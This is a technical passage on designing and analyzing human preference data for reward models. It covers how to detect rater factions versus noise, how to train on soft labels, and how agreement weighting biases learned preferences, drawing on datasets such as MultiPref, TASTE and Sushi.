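Repeats require at least two labels from each rater. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) show in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that one label per rater can be enough if raters choose among three outputs. They assume that a rater's score for an output is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and that the weights vary between raters. If half the raters have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, votes on every pair of outputs split 50:50.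 Pairwise voting with one vote per rater then can't distinguish this population from one that chooses at random, however many raters vote, but choices among three outputs can, given enough raters and enough variety in the outputs.

For example, suppose short, medium and long answers score −2, 0 and 2 for half the raters, and 2, 0 and −2 for the other half. Every pair splits 50:50, just as it would if raters chose at random. When offered all three answers, random raters would pick each a third of the time. Under the three-way version of the Bradley-Terry model, the divided raters would pick short 44% of the time, long 44% and medium 12%, because no rater scores medium highest.

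Identical raters who disliked medium answers could produce the same three-way vote, but they would also prefer long answers to medium ones in 79% of pairs. Developers can therefore rule out this explanation by also collecting pairwise comparisons. Full rankings of three outputs also work, because each ranking contains all three pairwise choices.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis et al., 2025) proves a similar result for a model in which scores can be correlated, so that a rater who likes one long answer tends to like another. Raters' choices of the best of three answers can reveal these correlations, but pairwise votes can't. For example, raters might see two almost identical long answers and a short one. Half of them prefer the long answers to the short one, and raters are evenly split between the two long answers. A model without correlations predicts that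 two thirds of raters will choose a long answer when they see all three, but only half do. In tests on several real datasets, modeling the correlations improved predictions of individual preferences.

Neither result proves that factions exist. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues model a continuous spread of tastes, with no distinct groups. The theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues use also assumes unlimited raters and known features, but chatbot answers have no agreed list of features. These results are a good reason to collect some three-way rankings, but not to stop collecting pairs.

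### A collection plan

Developers can combine these additions in one project. The costs below are relative to anonymous forced choices between two outputs.

| Addition | What it helps to measure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random code for each rater | Which labels came from the same person | Very little, apart from protecting privacy |
| Several raters per comparison | Disagreement between raters | Fewer different comparisons for the same budget |
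| Many labels per rater, with shared comparisons | Whether the same raters side together repeatedly | Less variety in the data |
| Repeats of about 2% of tasks | Disagreement of raters with themselves | 2% more judgments, plus return visits |
| Tie option, preferably with separate reasons | How many raters have no preference or can't compare | Fewer votes on which output is better |
| Rankings of three or more outputs | The spread of tastes and correlations between them | More reading per task |
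| Tag for the recruitment pool | Whether results depend on whom the developers hired | Very little for the tag, but a second pool may be expensive |

Rater codes offer the most information for the money. Shirali and colleagues, who proved that anonymous labels can't reveal the average reward, also show that linking two labels from the same person helps, even if the labels concern different prompts. They train a model to predict the probability that one person makes both choices. Developers can then give this model two copies of the same comparison, as if the person had judged it twice. This estimates the variance of p, the quantity that repeats measure, without collecting any repeats. The estimate depends on how well the model generalizes to identical comparisons, so a small set of real repeats is still worth having as a check.

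Developers need to plan how many comparisons raters have in common. Suppose 250 raters each make 200 judgments, with five raters per comparison. The 50,000 judgments cover 10,000 comparisons. With random assignment, two raters share only about three comparisons on average, too few to show whether they usually agree. The developers could instead have everyone judge the same 50 comparisons, which takes a quarter of the judgments. The other 37,500 judgments cover 7,500 comparisons, so the total falls from 10,000 to 7,550. A project considering a mixture of experts should probably accept this loss, though one that already intends to train a single model might not.

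The shared comparisons should cover the kinds of prompts the system will receive, because raters who disagree about length may agree about safety. Repeats are better spread over the whole dataset, so that the pooled estimate doesn't depend on a few unusual pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend randomizing the order of the outputs, to expose careless raters, and rewording a few questions, to expose preferences people form on the spot.

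### What public datasets allow

Few public datasets have all of this information. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined four datasets to compare two pools of raters on the same items, but two of the datasets, HelpSteer2 and PRISM, did not allow this comparison.

| Dataset | What it contains | What it can show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,461 pairs, each with labels from two crowdworkers and two screened experts on a five-point scale | Disagreement between raters and between pools | No planned repeats |
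| HelpSteer2 | Merged scores for several qualities of each response | How responses compare on each quality | No rater identities or pairwise choices in the standard release |
| PRISM | One participant per conversation | Patterns in one participant's ratings | No two raters judge the same item |

MultiPref is the best of the three for studying disagreement, since it keeps each rater's label and includes ties. But without repeated labels from the same rater on the same pair, it can't directly separate persistent disagreement from noise. The individual HelpSteer2 votes that Zhang and colleagues obtained show how often raters disagree, but testing for factions would also require rater IDs that link votes across pairs. HelpSteer2's separate quality scores make it more useful for training per-criterion heads. PRISM can show how one person's ratings vary, but not whether another person would rate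 the same answers differently.

Jha used MultiPref to compare experts with crowdworkers. Each pair had only two raters from each pool, so a pool that split had no majority. The main analysis therefore covers the 2,885 pairs on which the two raters within each pool agreed. The pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a label, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. In MT-Bench, another set of chatbot comparisons, the benchmark's creators and recruited experts gave different labels on 30.5% of 246 similar items and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

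These figures don't establish that the pools have different tastes. Suppose every rater came from a single pool and had an 82% chance of choosing the more popular response on each pair. If two randomly formed teams of two were each unanimous, they would still choose opposite winners about 9% of the time. Developers could test for a real difference by shuffling the expert and crowdworker tags among the four raters on each pair and checking whether the rate of opposite winners falls.

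The tags also identify factions poorly. Across the full dataset, the two expert raters on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time, although MultiPref assumed that raters within a pool would not vary. A mixture with one expert model for each pool would therefore leave much of the disagreement unexplained.

The choice of pool can still affect a reward model, which learns from individual comparisons. Both pools ranked the six chatbots in MultiPref in the same order because many of their differences canceled out in the averages. Those differences might not cancel out in reward-model training, though Jha did not test this. Jha found that three AI judges agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. Using AI judges to fill in missing labels may therefore shift the data toward the crowdworkers' choices, so developers should tag those labels as a separate pool.

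## Test the labels for structure

Developers can look for structure in the labels before training any model. Some tests need only the number of votes for each output, while others need a record of which rater cast each vote.

| Test | Labels needed | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance-corrected agreement | Votes or scores | Whether raters agree more than random ones would | Why they disagree |
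| Kendall's tau between raters | Rankings | How much of an order raters share | Why they disagree |
| Majority size | Votes | How often there is a clear winner | Whether the same raters keep losing |
| Majority cycles | Votes on three or more outputs | Random voting, and factions whose orders rotate | Most other factions |
| Additivity | Many votes on the same three outputs | Votes that no single set of Bradley-Terry scores fits | Whether factions caused the misfit |
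| Rater-by-rater matrix | Rater codes | Raters who side together, and outliers | Why an outlier differs |
| Shuffled identities | Rater codes | Whether the pattern in the matrix exceeds chance | What kind of lasting difference caused it |
| Held-out likelihood | Rater codes and many choices per rater | Whether several groups predict new choices better than one | Whether the groups are distinct or parts of a continuous range |

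Zhu and colleagues used several of these tests to conclude that the *TASTE* designers had no factions, but the data support only part of that conclusion.

### Agreement and majority size

Raw agreement is hard to interpret because raters choosing at random between two options agree half the time. Chance-corrected measures such as kappa set that level of agreement to 0. When a vote splits 70:30, two raters agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so the corrected figure is (0.58 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.16.

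Krippendorff's alpha extends this idea to scores, rankings and larger panels. Unlike a correlation, it treats differences in how raters use the scale as disagreement. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three Bangla speakers rated how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. The correlations between raters were about 0.17, but alpha was only 0.014, because one rater averaged 2.86 out of 5 and another 4.35. A low alpha on scores may therefore reflect scoring habits rather than differences in taste. Comparisons and rankings avoid this problem.

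Kendall's tau is the share of output pairs that two raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Two raters who rank four images and agree on four of the six pairs have a tau of 4/6 − 2/6 = 0.33. Developers should calculate tau for each prompt and then average the results, because overall rankings can hide disagreement. In Jha's comparison, experts and crowdworkers differed on individual items but ranked the six chatbots identically, for a tau of 1.00. That match was fragile, since at least one chatbot changed position in 28% of samples when Jha resampled the items.

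Majority size is the share of raters on the winning side. It looks like a separate piece of evidence, but in a panel of five both it and the mean tau depend only on how the votes split. Five raters form ten pairs. A 5:0 vote means that all ten pairs agree, which contributes +1 to tau. A 4:1 vote has six agreeing pairs and four disagreeing ones, for +0.2, and a 3:2 vote has four and six, for −0.2. Therefore:

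mean tau = share of 5:0 votes + 0.2 × share of 4:1 votes − 0.2 × share of 3:2 votes

Both measures give the same result whether the same two raters are outvoted in every 3:2 split or a different two are each time. Like chance-corrected agreement, they use only anonymous votes, and Saravanan and colleagues proved that anonymous votes cannot be used to distinguish noise from firm, opposite preferences.

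### What the TASTE designers' rankings showed

Zhu and colleagues had one cohort of five designers judge aesthetic criteria and another cohort of five judge how well the images matched a written description. Each criterion had its own 80 prompts, with one image per prompt from each of the four generators. For every prompt, all five designers in the cohort compared the four images in pairs, and the researchers turned each designer's choices into a ranking.

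The researchers also looked for majority cycles, in which most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one cycle among the four images.

| Cohort and criterion | Mean tau | Mean majority | Prompts with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics: overall preference | 0.159 | 0.744 | 15.0% |
| Aesthetics: mood and tone | 0.147 | 0.737 | 12.5% |
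| Aesthetics: visual hierarchy | 0.128 | 0.734 | 8.7% |
| Aesthetics: color harmony | 0.103 | 0.723 | 13.8% |
| Aesthetics: typography | 0.119 | 0.733 | 7.5% |
| Descriptions: overall preference | 0.163 | 0.745 | 15.0% |
| Descriptions: color accuracy | 0.144 | 0.741 | 11.3% |
| Descriptions: spatial accuracy | 0.182 | 0.750 | 15.0% |
| Descriptions: typography | 0.224 | 0.767 | 6.2% |
| Random rankings | 0 | 0.688 | 21.1% |

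Zhu and colleagues list 0.625 as the mean majority for random rankings, but the vote distribution in their appendix gives 0.6 × 20/32 + 0.8 × 10/32 + 1 × 2/32 = 0.688. The designers' mean majority is still above 0.688 on every criterion, though by a smaller margin than in the published comparison.

Across the nine criteria, 17.3% of votes were 5:0, 36.1% were 4:1 and 46.6% were 3:2. The formula above gives 0.173 + 0.072 − 0.093 = 0.152, which matches the average of the tau column.

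Cycle rates were below the random rate on all nine criteria, and significantly so on four. Across the criteria, 84 of 720 prompts had cycles, compared with about 152 expected from random rankings. Zhu and colleagues reason that factions would raise the cycle rate above the random rate, while a weak shared order with noise would put it below. They conclude that the low rates rule out both random raters and factions.

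The agreement and cycle rates together make a strong case that the raters are not random. The argument against factions depends entirely on the assumption that factions produce many cycles.

### Factions often produce few cycles

Two factions with fixed orders never produce a majority cycle when the number of raters is odd. One faction must be larger, so the majority follows its order in every comparison. This holds even if the two orders are exact opposites.

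Suppose 70% of raters rank the outputs one way, 30% rank them the opposite way, and the developers draw five raters at random for each prompt. Two raters belong to the same faction with probability 0.58 and have a tau of 1. Otherwise they have a tau of −1. The mean is 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16. The votes split as follows:

| Population | 5:0 | 4:1 | 3:2 | Mean tau | Mean majority | Prompts with a cycle |
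|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed factions, 70:30 | 17.0% | 38.9% | 44.1% | 0.160 | 0.746 | 0% |
| TASTE, average of nine criteria | 17.3% | 36.1% | 46.6% | 0.152 | 0.741 | 11.7% |
| Random rankings | 6.3% | 31.3% | 62.5% | 0 | 0.688 | 21.1% |

The two factions almost reproduce TASTE's agreement figures, and come even closer to its figures for overall aesthetic preference (0.159 and 0.744). They produce fewer cycles than TASTE. The match is only a demonstration, because real designers make errors and TASTE used the same five people for every prompt in a cohort.

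These tests can also miss factions when the panel is fixed. Suppose three of the five designers share one taste and the other two share an unrelated one. For each prompt, each designer ranks the images in their faction's order with probability 0.62 and at random otherwise. Two designers in the same faction both follow its order 0.62² = 38% of the time, so their mean tau is 0.38. Designers in different factions have a mean tau of 0. Four of the ten pairs are in the same faction, so the panel's mean tau is 0.4 × 0.38 = 0.15, as in TASTE.

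In this panel, any given three images form a cycle on 4.5% of prompts, compared with 6.9% for random rankings. Four images contain four sets of three, so at most 4 × 4.5% = 18% of prompts have a cycle. This is below the 21.1% rate for random rankings, even though the panel was built from two factions.

More factions don't necessarily cause cycles either. Suppose the outputs lie along a line, such as length, and each rater likes outputs less the further they are from a favorite point. Such preferences are called single-peaked, and an odd number of raters who have them never produces a majority cycle. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) prove this in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* and credit the idea of single-peaked preferences to Black (1948).

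If raters have single-peaked preferences over short, medium and long answers, none of them ranks medium last. In a majority cycle, most raters would prefer short to medium, most would prefer medium to long, and most would prefer long to short. Any two majorities of the same panel share at least one rater, so someone would prefer long to short and short to medium. That rater would rank medium last, which contradicts single-peakedness. The same argument rules out the cycle in the other direction. Raters with single-peaked preferences could therefore split into sharply separate factions that want short, medium and long answers without producing a cycle.

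If raters all score answers by a weighted sum of completeness and concision but use different weights, the preference between any two answers can change only once as the weight moves from one criterion to the other. Elkind and colleagues call such preferences single-crossing. The majority then agrees with the rater whose weight is in the middle, so again there are no cycles. The cycle test therefore cannot detect this kind of disagreement, even though it favors per-criterion heads.

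Cycles do appear when three factions have rotating orders, as in the earlier example (X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y). If the factions are equally common, a panel of five has a cycle whenever it divides 2:2:1, so that no faction has a majority. This happens in 90 of the 243 equally likely ways to assign five raters to three factions, or 37%. If everyone ranks a fourth output last, the rate stays at 37%, well above the random rate of 21.1%. But if the three factions have unrelated orders, the rate is only about 6%. A high cycle rate would therefore be evidence of factions with rotating orders, but we could infer little about factions in general from a low one.

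Elections also suggest that voters can form distinct groups even when cycles are rare. Elkind and colleagues cite several studies that found few cycles in real elections, although voters divide into parties.

Zhu and colleagues' own comparison data also weaken their inference. They drew panels of five from Sushi, a dataset in which 5,000 people in Japan ranked ten kinds of sushi, and from MovieLens, which contains film ratings. The cycle rates were 10.7% and 14.6%, similar to the designers', so by the rule applied to the designers, neither dataset would have any factions. Yet Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model*, divided the people in Sushi into six groups with different rankings and the MovieLens users into five.

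### Do the score differences add up?

Votes on three outputs allow another test. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. If A gets 70% of the vote against B, and B gets 70% against C, each difference is 0.85, so A should lead C by 1.69 and get 84% of the vote. If the raters were instead split 70:30 into two factions with opposite rankings, A would get only 70% against C, because the same people would form the majority in every comparison.

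A vote well below 84% therefore shows that one set of Bradley-Terry scores doesn't fit, but not that factions are the reason. Suppose all raters share the order A-B-C but pay attention only half of the time and otherwise choose at random. When they pay attention, they prefer A to B and B to C with probability 90%, and A to C with probability 98.8%.

| Population | A over B | B over C | A over C | Bradley-Terry prediction for A over C |
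|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of Bradley-Terry scores | 70% | 70% | 84% | 84% |
| Two opposed factions, 70:30 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 84% |
| Shared order, half of choices random | 70% | 70% | 74% | 84% |
| Two opposed factions, 50:50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The careless population's labels deviate from the prediction almost as much as the factions' labels do. The result would be the same if half the raters always paid attention and the other half never did. Misfit can also arise because raters notice different features in different comparisons, such as accuracy when judging A against B but tone when judging A against C.

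In the last row, by contrast, two equal and opposed factions fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, because giving every response the same score predicts the 50:50 votes. Passing the test is therefore not evidence against factions.

The test also needs well over 100 votes on each pair to reliably tell 70% from 84% in a single set of three outputs, because the prediction comes from two uncertain vote shares. Panels of five raters are useful only if developers pool many sets of three. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a formal test of whether a dataset of comparisons fits the Bradley-Terry model, and analyzes how large a departure must be for such a test to detect it. Developers can use a test like this to decide whether Bradley-Terry scores are adequate, but if they aren't, developers need rater codes to find out why.

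### Which raters side together?

If the labels include rater codes, developers can calculate the mean tau for each pair of raters across all prompts and put the results in a matrix. The table below shows three panels of five raters, each with an overall mean tau of 0.15.

| Panel | Tau for each pair of raters | Each rater's average with the others |
|---|---|---|
| No group or outlier | 0.15 for all ten pairs | 0.15 for all five |
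| One outlier | 0.25 for the six pairs among the other four, 0 for the outlier's four pairs | 0.19 for four raters, 0 for the outlier |
| Factions of three and two | 0.38 for the four pairs within a faction, 0 for the six pairs across factions | 0.19 for three raters, 0.10 for two |

The third row is the fixed panel described earlier, in which the cycle test would have found no factions. In the matrix, the factions appear as groups of raters with high agreement among themselves and low agreement with everyone else.

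Eighty prompts are enough to detect a pattern this large. Tau between two random rankings of four images has a standard deviation of 0.49, so its average over 80 prompts has a standard error of about 0.05. The gap between 0.38 and 0 would be clear even on a single criterion.

Zhu and colleagues calculated these matrices but published only each designer's average and some details about the most extreme pairs. One designer in the aesthetics cohort was in the most-disagreeing pair on all five criteria and never in the most-agreeing pair, and one in the descriptions cohort was in the most-disagreeing pair on three of the four criteria. Zhu and colleagues treat both as outliers and suggest giving these designers' labels less weight or collecting a second round of labels.

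The evidence of an outlier is much stronger in the first cohort. If the five designers were interchangeable, each would have a 40% chance of being in the most-disagreeing pair on any criterion. If the criteria were also independent, some designer would be in that pair on all five criteria about 5% of the time. The chance falls below 1% if the same designer must also never be in the most-agreeing pair. But some designer would be in the most-disagreeing pair on at least three of four criteria about 75% of the time, so this count alone is weak evidence of an outlier in the descriptions cohort.

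A designer who is a clear outlier could be careless, have unusual personal taste, or be the only member of a faction on the panel. Repeated judgments by that designer would help identify carelessness. Zhu and colleagues argue that a single outlier explains why disagreement is high but cycles are rare. That is true, but a lone member of a rival faction would have the same effect, because the other four would win every vote on which they agreed.

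Outliers are also not necessarily a separate kind of rater. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how inconsistently people judged similar prompts about harm and found a continuous range, with no gap between good and bad raters. In any panel of five, someone will have the lowest agreement with the others. Giving that person less weight could reduce noise, or it could discount the only rater who represents a minority.

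A panel of five is too small to rule out factions among designers generally. If 30% of all designers belong to a faction, a random panel of five has a 17% chance of including none of them and a 36% chance of including only one. More than half of such panels would therefore have too few members of the faction to show that they agree with one another, however many prompts the panel rated.

Sadab and Sakhawat show how much results can depend on which few people do the rating. The usual analysis of their emoji ratings found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of language models. When they treated the three raters as a sample from a larger population, none of the differences was significant. Leaving out each rater in turn changed the winning model in two of the three cases. They estimate that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters with the same 290 sentences, and that three raters could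 not produce one however many sentences they rated. Developers who find an outlier among their raters should likewise repeat their main analysis without that rater to see what changes.

### Shuffle the raters' identities

Some pairs of raters in a matrix will agree more than others by chance. To find out how much variation to expect from chance, developers can randomly shuffle each prompt's rankings among the raters who judged it, recalculate the matrix, and measure how much its entries vary. They repeat this thousands of times. If the entries vary more in the real matrix than in almost all of the shuffled ones, some raters have lasting habits or preferences.

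This is called a permutation test. Because each prompt keeps the same set of rankings, the vote splits, mean tau, majority size and cycle rate don't change. The test therefore uses exactly the information those measures leave out.

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) uses this method to test whether raters have their own ways of explaining their labels. In one dataset, the rater's identity accounted for an average of 3.9% of the variation in features of the explanations. After shuffling, the average was 0.6%, and at most one of the 5,000 shuffles matched the real figure. The effect is very unlikely to be chance, but it is small, and a developer who found a similar effect among raters might gain little from modeling it.

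A significant result doesn't prove that the raters form factions, because one careless rater can also make the matrix entries uneven. The test can also miss stable tastes. If five designers each have a different taste and every pair agrees equally often, all ten entries will be about equal, with or without shuffling. Developers need repeated judgments to detect this kind of persistent disagreement.

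Zhu and colleagues' dataset suits this test because it links each designer's rankings across prompts. The result would be better evidence about factions in the two cohorts than the cycle rates are. Using all five aesthetic criteria, which together cover 400 prompts, would reduce the standard error of each entry to about 0.025.

Shuffling tags for recruitment pools or demographic groups, such as MultiPref's expert and crowdworker tags, works the same way. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) discusses an earlier method that attributes disagreement to a grouping of raters if they disagree overall but not within any group. The paper points out that this works only in the extreme case where one grouping explains all of the disagreement, and that estimates from a few labels per item are very noisy. Pooling many comparisons reduces the noise, and measuring how much of the disagreement a tag explains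 avoids a yes-or-no answer.

### Compare one group with several

The most direct test for factions among raters is whether assuming they exist improves predictions. Developers set aside some of each rater's choices. They use the rest to fit models with one group, two groups and so on, and to estimate which group each rater belongs to. They then compare the probabilities the models assign to the choices they set aside.

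A common measure is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual choice, averaged over choices. Lower is better. In the earlier example of a 70:30 vote, five sixths of raters favor A, the rest favor B, and all choose their favorite 80% of the time. The best single prediction for all raters, 70:30, has a log loss of 0.61. A two-group model that is given each rater's group predicts 80:20 or 20:80 and has a log loss of 0.50.

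Without codes to link a rater's choices, the two-group model could only predict 70:30 for everyone and would gain nothing.

Fit on the training data is a much less reliable test, because adding groups almost always improves it. *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations* (Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues, 2026) simulated a population with two equal groups. When allowed four groups, its method split the population into groups of 40%, 39%, 11% and 10%, and the fit improved because the extra groups were fitting noise.

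To avoid this, analysts often look for an "elbow", the number of groups after which the fit improves much more slowly. Aledo and colleagues used this rule on the pooled vote shares from Sushi. The fit was 66% with one order, 91% with two and 97% with four. The gains after that were small, so they chose four.

But their method uses only pooled vote shares, so it cannot distinguish noise in raters' choices from real groups of raters. If all raters share the order A-B-C but each picks the higher-ranked output 70% of the time in every comparison, the vote shares are identical to those of two groups with opposite orders, split 70:30. The method would fit those two groups perfectly even though neither exists.

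Held-out choices give a better basis for choosing the number of groups. For MovieLens, the elbow rule left Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues undecided between five groups and 11. They had set aside one preference per user and compared how well each model predicted it. The median probability the model gave to the correct answer was 0.82 with five groups and 0.80 with 11, so they preferred five.

The same researchers tested their method on simulated raters from three groups. The model predicted 75% of missing preferences correctly when it assumed one group, 79.1% with three and 79.0% with five. Held-out predictions can therefore show that one group is too few, but they may barely distinguish the true number from a larger one. A sensible rule is to choose the smallest number that predicts about as well as the best, since adding experts leaves each with less data to learn from.

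The answer also depends on the model. On the same sushi data, Aledo and colleagues chose four groups and Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues chose six. Pearce and Erosheva (2023), in *Modeling Preferences*, combined the rankings with the same people's scores, estimated the number of groups along with the other unknowns, and found eight. Software can matter too. *BayesMallows* (2019) reports that its results differ somewhat from those of Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues because a bug affected the sushi groups they found. *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices* (2022) compares several kinds of mixture on this dataset and finds that one based on an extension of the Bradley-Terry model overfits, performing better on its training data than on test data.

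All of these studies found that one shared order was inadequate for sushi, but they found different numbers of groups, which suggests that the boundaries may be partly artificial. People could vary continuously in how much they like sea urchin, for example, and a mixture would divide that range into as many groups as the data and the model supported. The mixture may still improve predictions, but a model with a separate score or set of weights for each rater might fit continuous variation more naturally.

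Careless raters can also look like a faction in this test. Suppose half the raters choose the better output 90% of the time and the other half choose at random. The vote again splits 70:30, and predicting 70% for every rater gives a log loss of 0.61. A model that separates careful from careless raters has a log loss of 0.51. The improvement of 0.10 is close to the 0.11 from the two groups with opposite favorites. A mixture of experts would have learned to distinguish careless raters from careful ones, which is useful for cleaning data but not for serving users.

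Developers should therefore compare the mixture with a stronger single-order model that estimates how reliable each rater is. This model would make the same predictions as the mixture in the example with careless raters, but not in the one with opposite favorites, because no level of reliability explains why some raters choose the less popular output 80% of the time.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) tests a similar distinction with 31 participants and 17 choices. Its null hypothesis is that everyone leans the same way on each choice, though some people may be more consistent than others. The analysis compares each of the 2¹⁷ = 131,072 possible patterns of shared leanings with a model that lets every person lean either way. Even the best shared pattern fits far worse. This result rules out a shared order with different levels of noise, but it doesn't show that people fall into groups,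 because each person could have a different taste.

Everyone in the sushi study ranked the same ten items, but chatbot answers differ from prompt to prompt, so a fixed ranking cannot define a faction. To apply these methods to chatbots, developers can instead describe each answer by features such as length and estimate how much each feature affects each rater's choices.

Sadab and Sakhawat estimated how the number of emojis affected each of three raters' scores. One rater gave 0.33 points more for each additional emoji, another gave 0.09 more, and the third showed no clear preference. Three raters are too few to show whether such preferences form groups. With a few hundred raters who each judge the same 50 comparisons, developers could plot everyone's preference for length. Two separate peaks would suggest factions if the gap between them is larger than the error in estimating each rater's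 preference. A single broad peak would suggest a continuous range of tastes, and a single narrow peak would suggest that raters differ little on length.

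## Train one model on soft labels

An aggregate reward model is the simplest design when the tests find no factions, or when one policy will serve everyone and separate scores wouldn't improve it. Training it on soft labels takes only a small change to the standard loss. Suppose a fraction q of raters preferred output A to output B, and d = s(A) − s(B) is the difference between the model's scores. The loss for that comparison is:

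loss = −q × ln σ(d) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − σ(d))

The slope of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − q, the predicted vote share minus the actual one. Training therefore raises d when the prediction is too low, lowers it when the prediction is too high, and stops when the two match. Keeping only the majority's choice rounds q to 0 or 1.

### Soft labels and separate votes

Developers can also skip the averaging and treat each vote as its own training example. Without weights, this changes almost nothing. Suppose raters vote 3:2 for the long answer and the model currently scores both answers equally. Each vote for the long answer has a slope of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and each vote for the short one has a slope of 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The five slopes add up to −0.5, which is five times the soft label's slope of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

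With n raters, separate votes give n times the soft label's gradient at any score difference, because the loss is a linear function of q. If every comparison has the same number of raters, developers can offset this factor by adjusting the size of the training steps. If panel sizes vary, as in HelpSteer2, separate votes would give a five-rater comparison 5/3 as much influence as a three-rater one.

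Zhu and colleagues trained their *TASTE* model on separate votes and write that this gives about five times more independent gradient signal. The gradient is five times larger, but it contains no extra information because it comes from the same five votes. Training on separate votes can still give different results from training on soft labels, because training uses small random batches and the model sees the votes on one comparison at different times. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) tested this with image classifiers and found that separate votes worked better than soft labels when each image had only a few votes, and equally well with the full set of votes.

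Collecting finer labels does add information. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that any labels whose average equals the population's vote share lead to the same expected loss, but that finer labels make a model less prone to overfit a limited dataset. They simulated raters with an existing reward model and trained a small Llama model on the resulting labels. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, accuracy was 76.7% with win-or-lose labels, 80.2% when ties were possible, 81.0% with five levels and 81.9% with the exact vote share. Their theory assumes that each rater is a random draw from the population the developers care about. If a company hires only technical writers, more votes or finer labels will only give a more precise estimate of technical writers' preferences.

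### Weighting comparisons moves the target

"Agreement weighting" can mean giving more weight either to comparisons on which raters agreed or to raters who usually agree with the others. Zhu and colleagues use the term for both.

Weighting comparisons can bias a reward model because the model generalizes across similar comparisons and learns a weighted average of their vote shares. Suppose 70% of all possible raters would prefer A in each of many similar comparisons, and five of them vote on each. Some panels will be unanimous by chance, and about 69 out of 70 of those will favor A. Giving unanimous panels more weight therefore raises the average above 70%. Weighting would be harmless if the model could fit each comparison separately, because the loss for each pair would still be lowest at its own vote share.

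The table shows what probability a model would learn under each of two weightings. Weighting by majority size, which is the winner's share of the votes, gives votes of 3:2, 4:1 and 5:0 weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Weighting by vote margin, which is the winner's share minus the loser's, gives them weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.

| True share for A | Soft labels, unweighted | Weighted by majority size | Weighted by vote margin | Majority's choice only |
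|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 62% | 67% | 68% |
| 70% | 70% | 73% | 80% | 84% |
| 90% | 90% | 92% | 94% | 99% |

For contested comparisons, weighting by vote margin distorts the target nearly as much as discarding the minority's votes. Policy training then magnifies the error. With β = 5, a true 70% share for A should multiply the odds of A over B by 69. Weighting by majority size raises that factor to about 150, and weighting by vote margin raises it to about 930.

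The distortion is also proportionally largest where raters disagree most. Weighting by vote margin increases the learned score difference by 75% for a 60:40 population but by only 27% for a 90:10 one. Developers who use this weighting to make the model more cautious about contested pairs will make it less cautious. Exaggerating some score differences more than others can also change how the model ranks outputs, which without weighting would follow their Borda count.

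Discarding tied votes has a similar effect, because it gives them a weight of zero. If 70% of all raters would prefer one response and four of them vote on each comparison, dropping every 2:2 vote raises the learned probability to 77%.

Developers can avoid the shift by taking the weight and the label from different votes. For example, they could use three raters' votes as the soft label and the agreement between two other raters as the weight. Chance agreement between those two is unrelated to how the other three voted, so the weighted average of the labels stays correct for comparisons with the same true share. The label is noisier, though, because it comes from three votes instead of five.

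Weighting may still produce a better policy, even though it makes the predicted votes less accurate. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) tested this with Direct Preference Optimization. Its method multiplies the score difference inside the loss by the vote margin, so a 50:50 comparison has no influence. On everyday planning tasks, the resulting policy beat GPT-4's plans 72% of the time. A policy trained on majority labels won 66%, and one trained to match the soft labels won 36%, although it predicted preferences best of the three on average.

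The soft labels in that experiment were an AI model's confidence in its own choices, not human votes, and the same model judged the final plans. The paper's explanation is that matching the soft labels keeps the policy close to its training data, where the most common answer may not be a good one. Developers who use a separate reward model have another remedy. They can raise β to make the policy more decisive while keeping scores that correspond to votes.

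### Weighting raters can silence a faction

Giving less weight to raters who disagree with the others works well if those raters are careless, but badly if they belong to a minority faction. Suppose 70% of raters always prefer long answers and 30% always prefer short ones. If each rater is weighted by the share of raters who agree with them, the long answer's share of the vote rises from 70% to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 84%. Many methods repeat the calculation, measuring each rater's agreement with the newly weighted vote. Each round multiplies the long answer's odds by 7/3, so its share rises to 93%, then 97%, and approaches 100%.

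A statistical model of rater reliability can even reverse a minority's votes. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a survey of voting theory in AI, notes that developers often reweight raters by their estimated reliability, and that such methods depend on an assumption about how raters err. Suppose developers assume that every comparison has one right answer, but raters belong to two factions and follow their own faction's taste 90% of the time. The larger faction's raters will seem right 90% of the time and the smaller faction's only 10%. Under the developers' assumption, a vote from someone who is usually wrong is evidence for the other output. Unless the developers forbid negative weights, the model will count the minority's votes for short answers as support for long ones.

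A careless rater would agree with the majority about half the time, so agreement below that level suggests that a rater may have opposing tastes. A rater who shares the majority's taste on half of the comparisons and opposes it on the other half is harder to recognize, because their agreement also averages 50% and they get the same zero weight as someone who clicks at random. Having raters judge the same comparison twice can distinguish the two. A rater who follows a firm taste 90% of the time will give the same answer both times in 82% of cases, compared with 50% for a random rater.

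Weighting raters is safer when it corrects an unbalanced pool. If a group makes up 10% of raters but 30% of users, developers can increase its weight to match its share of users.

### Estimating the split from one vote

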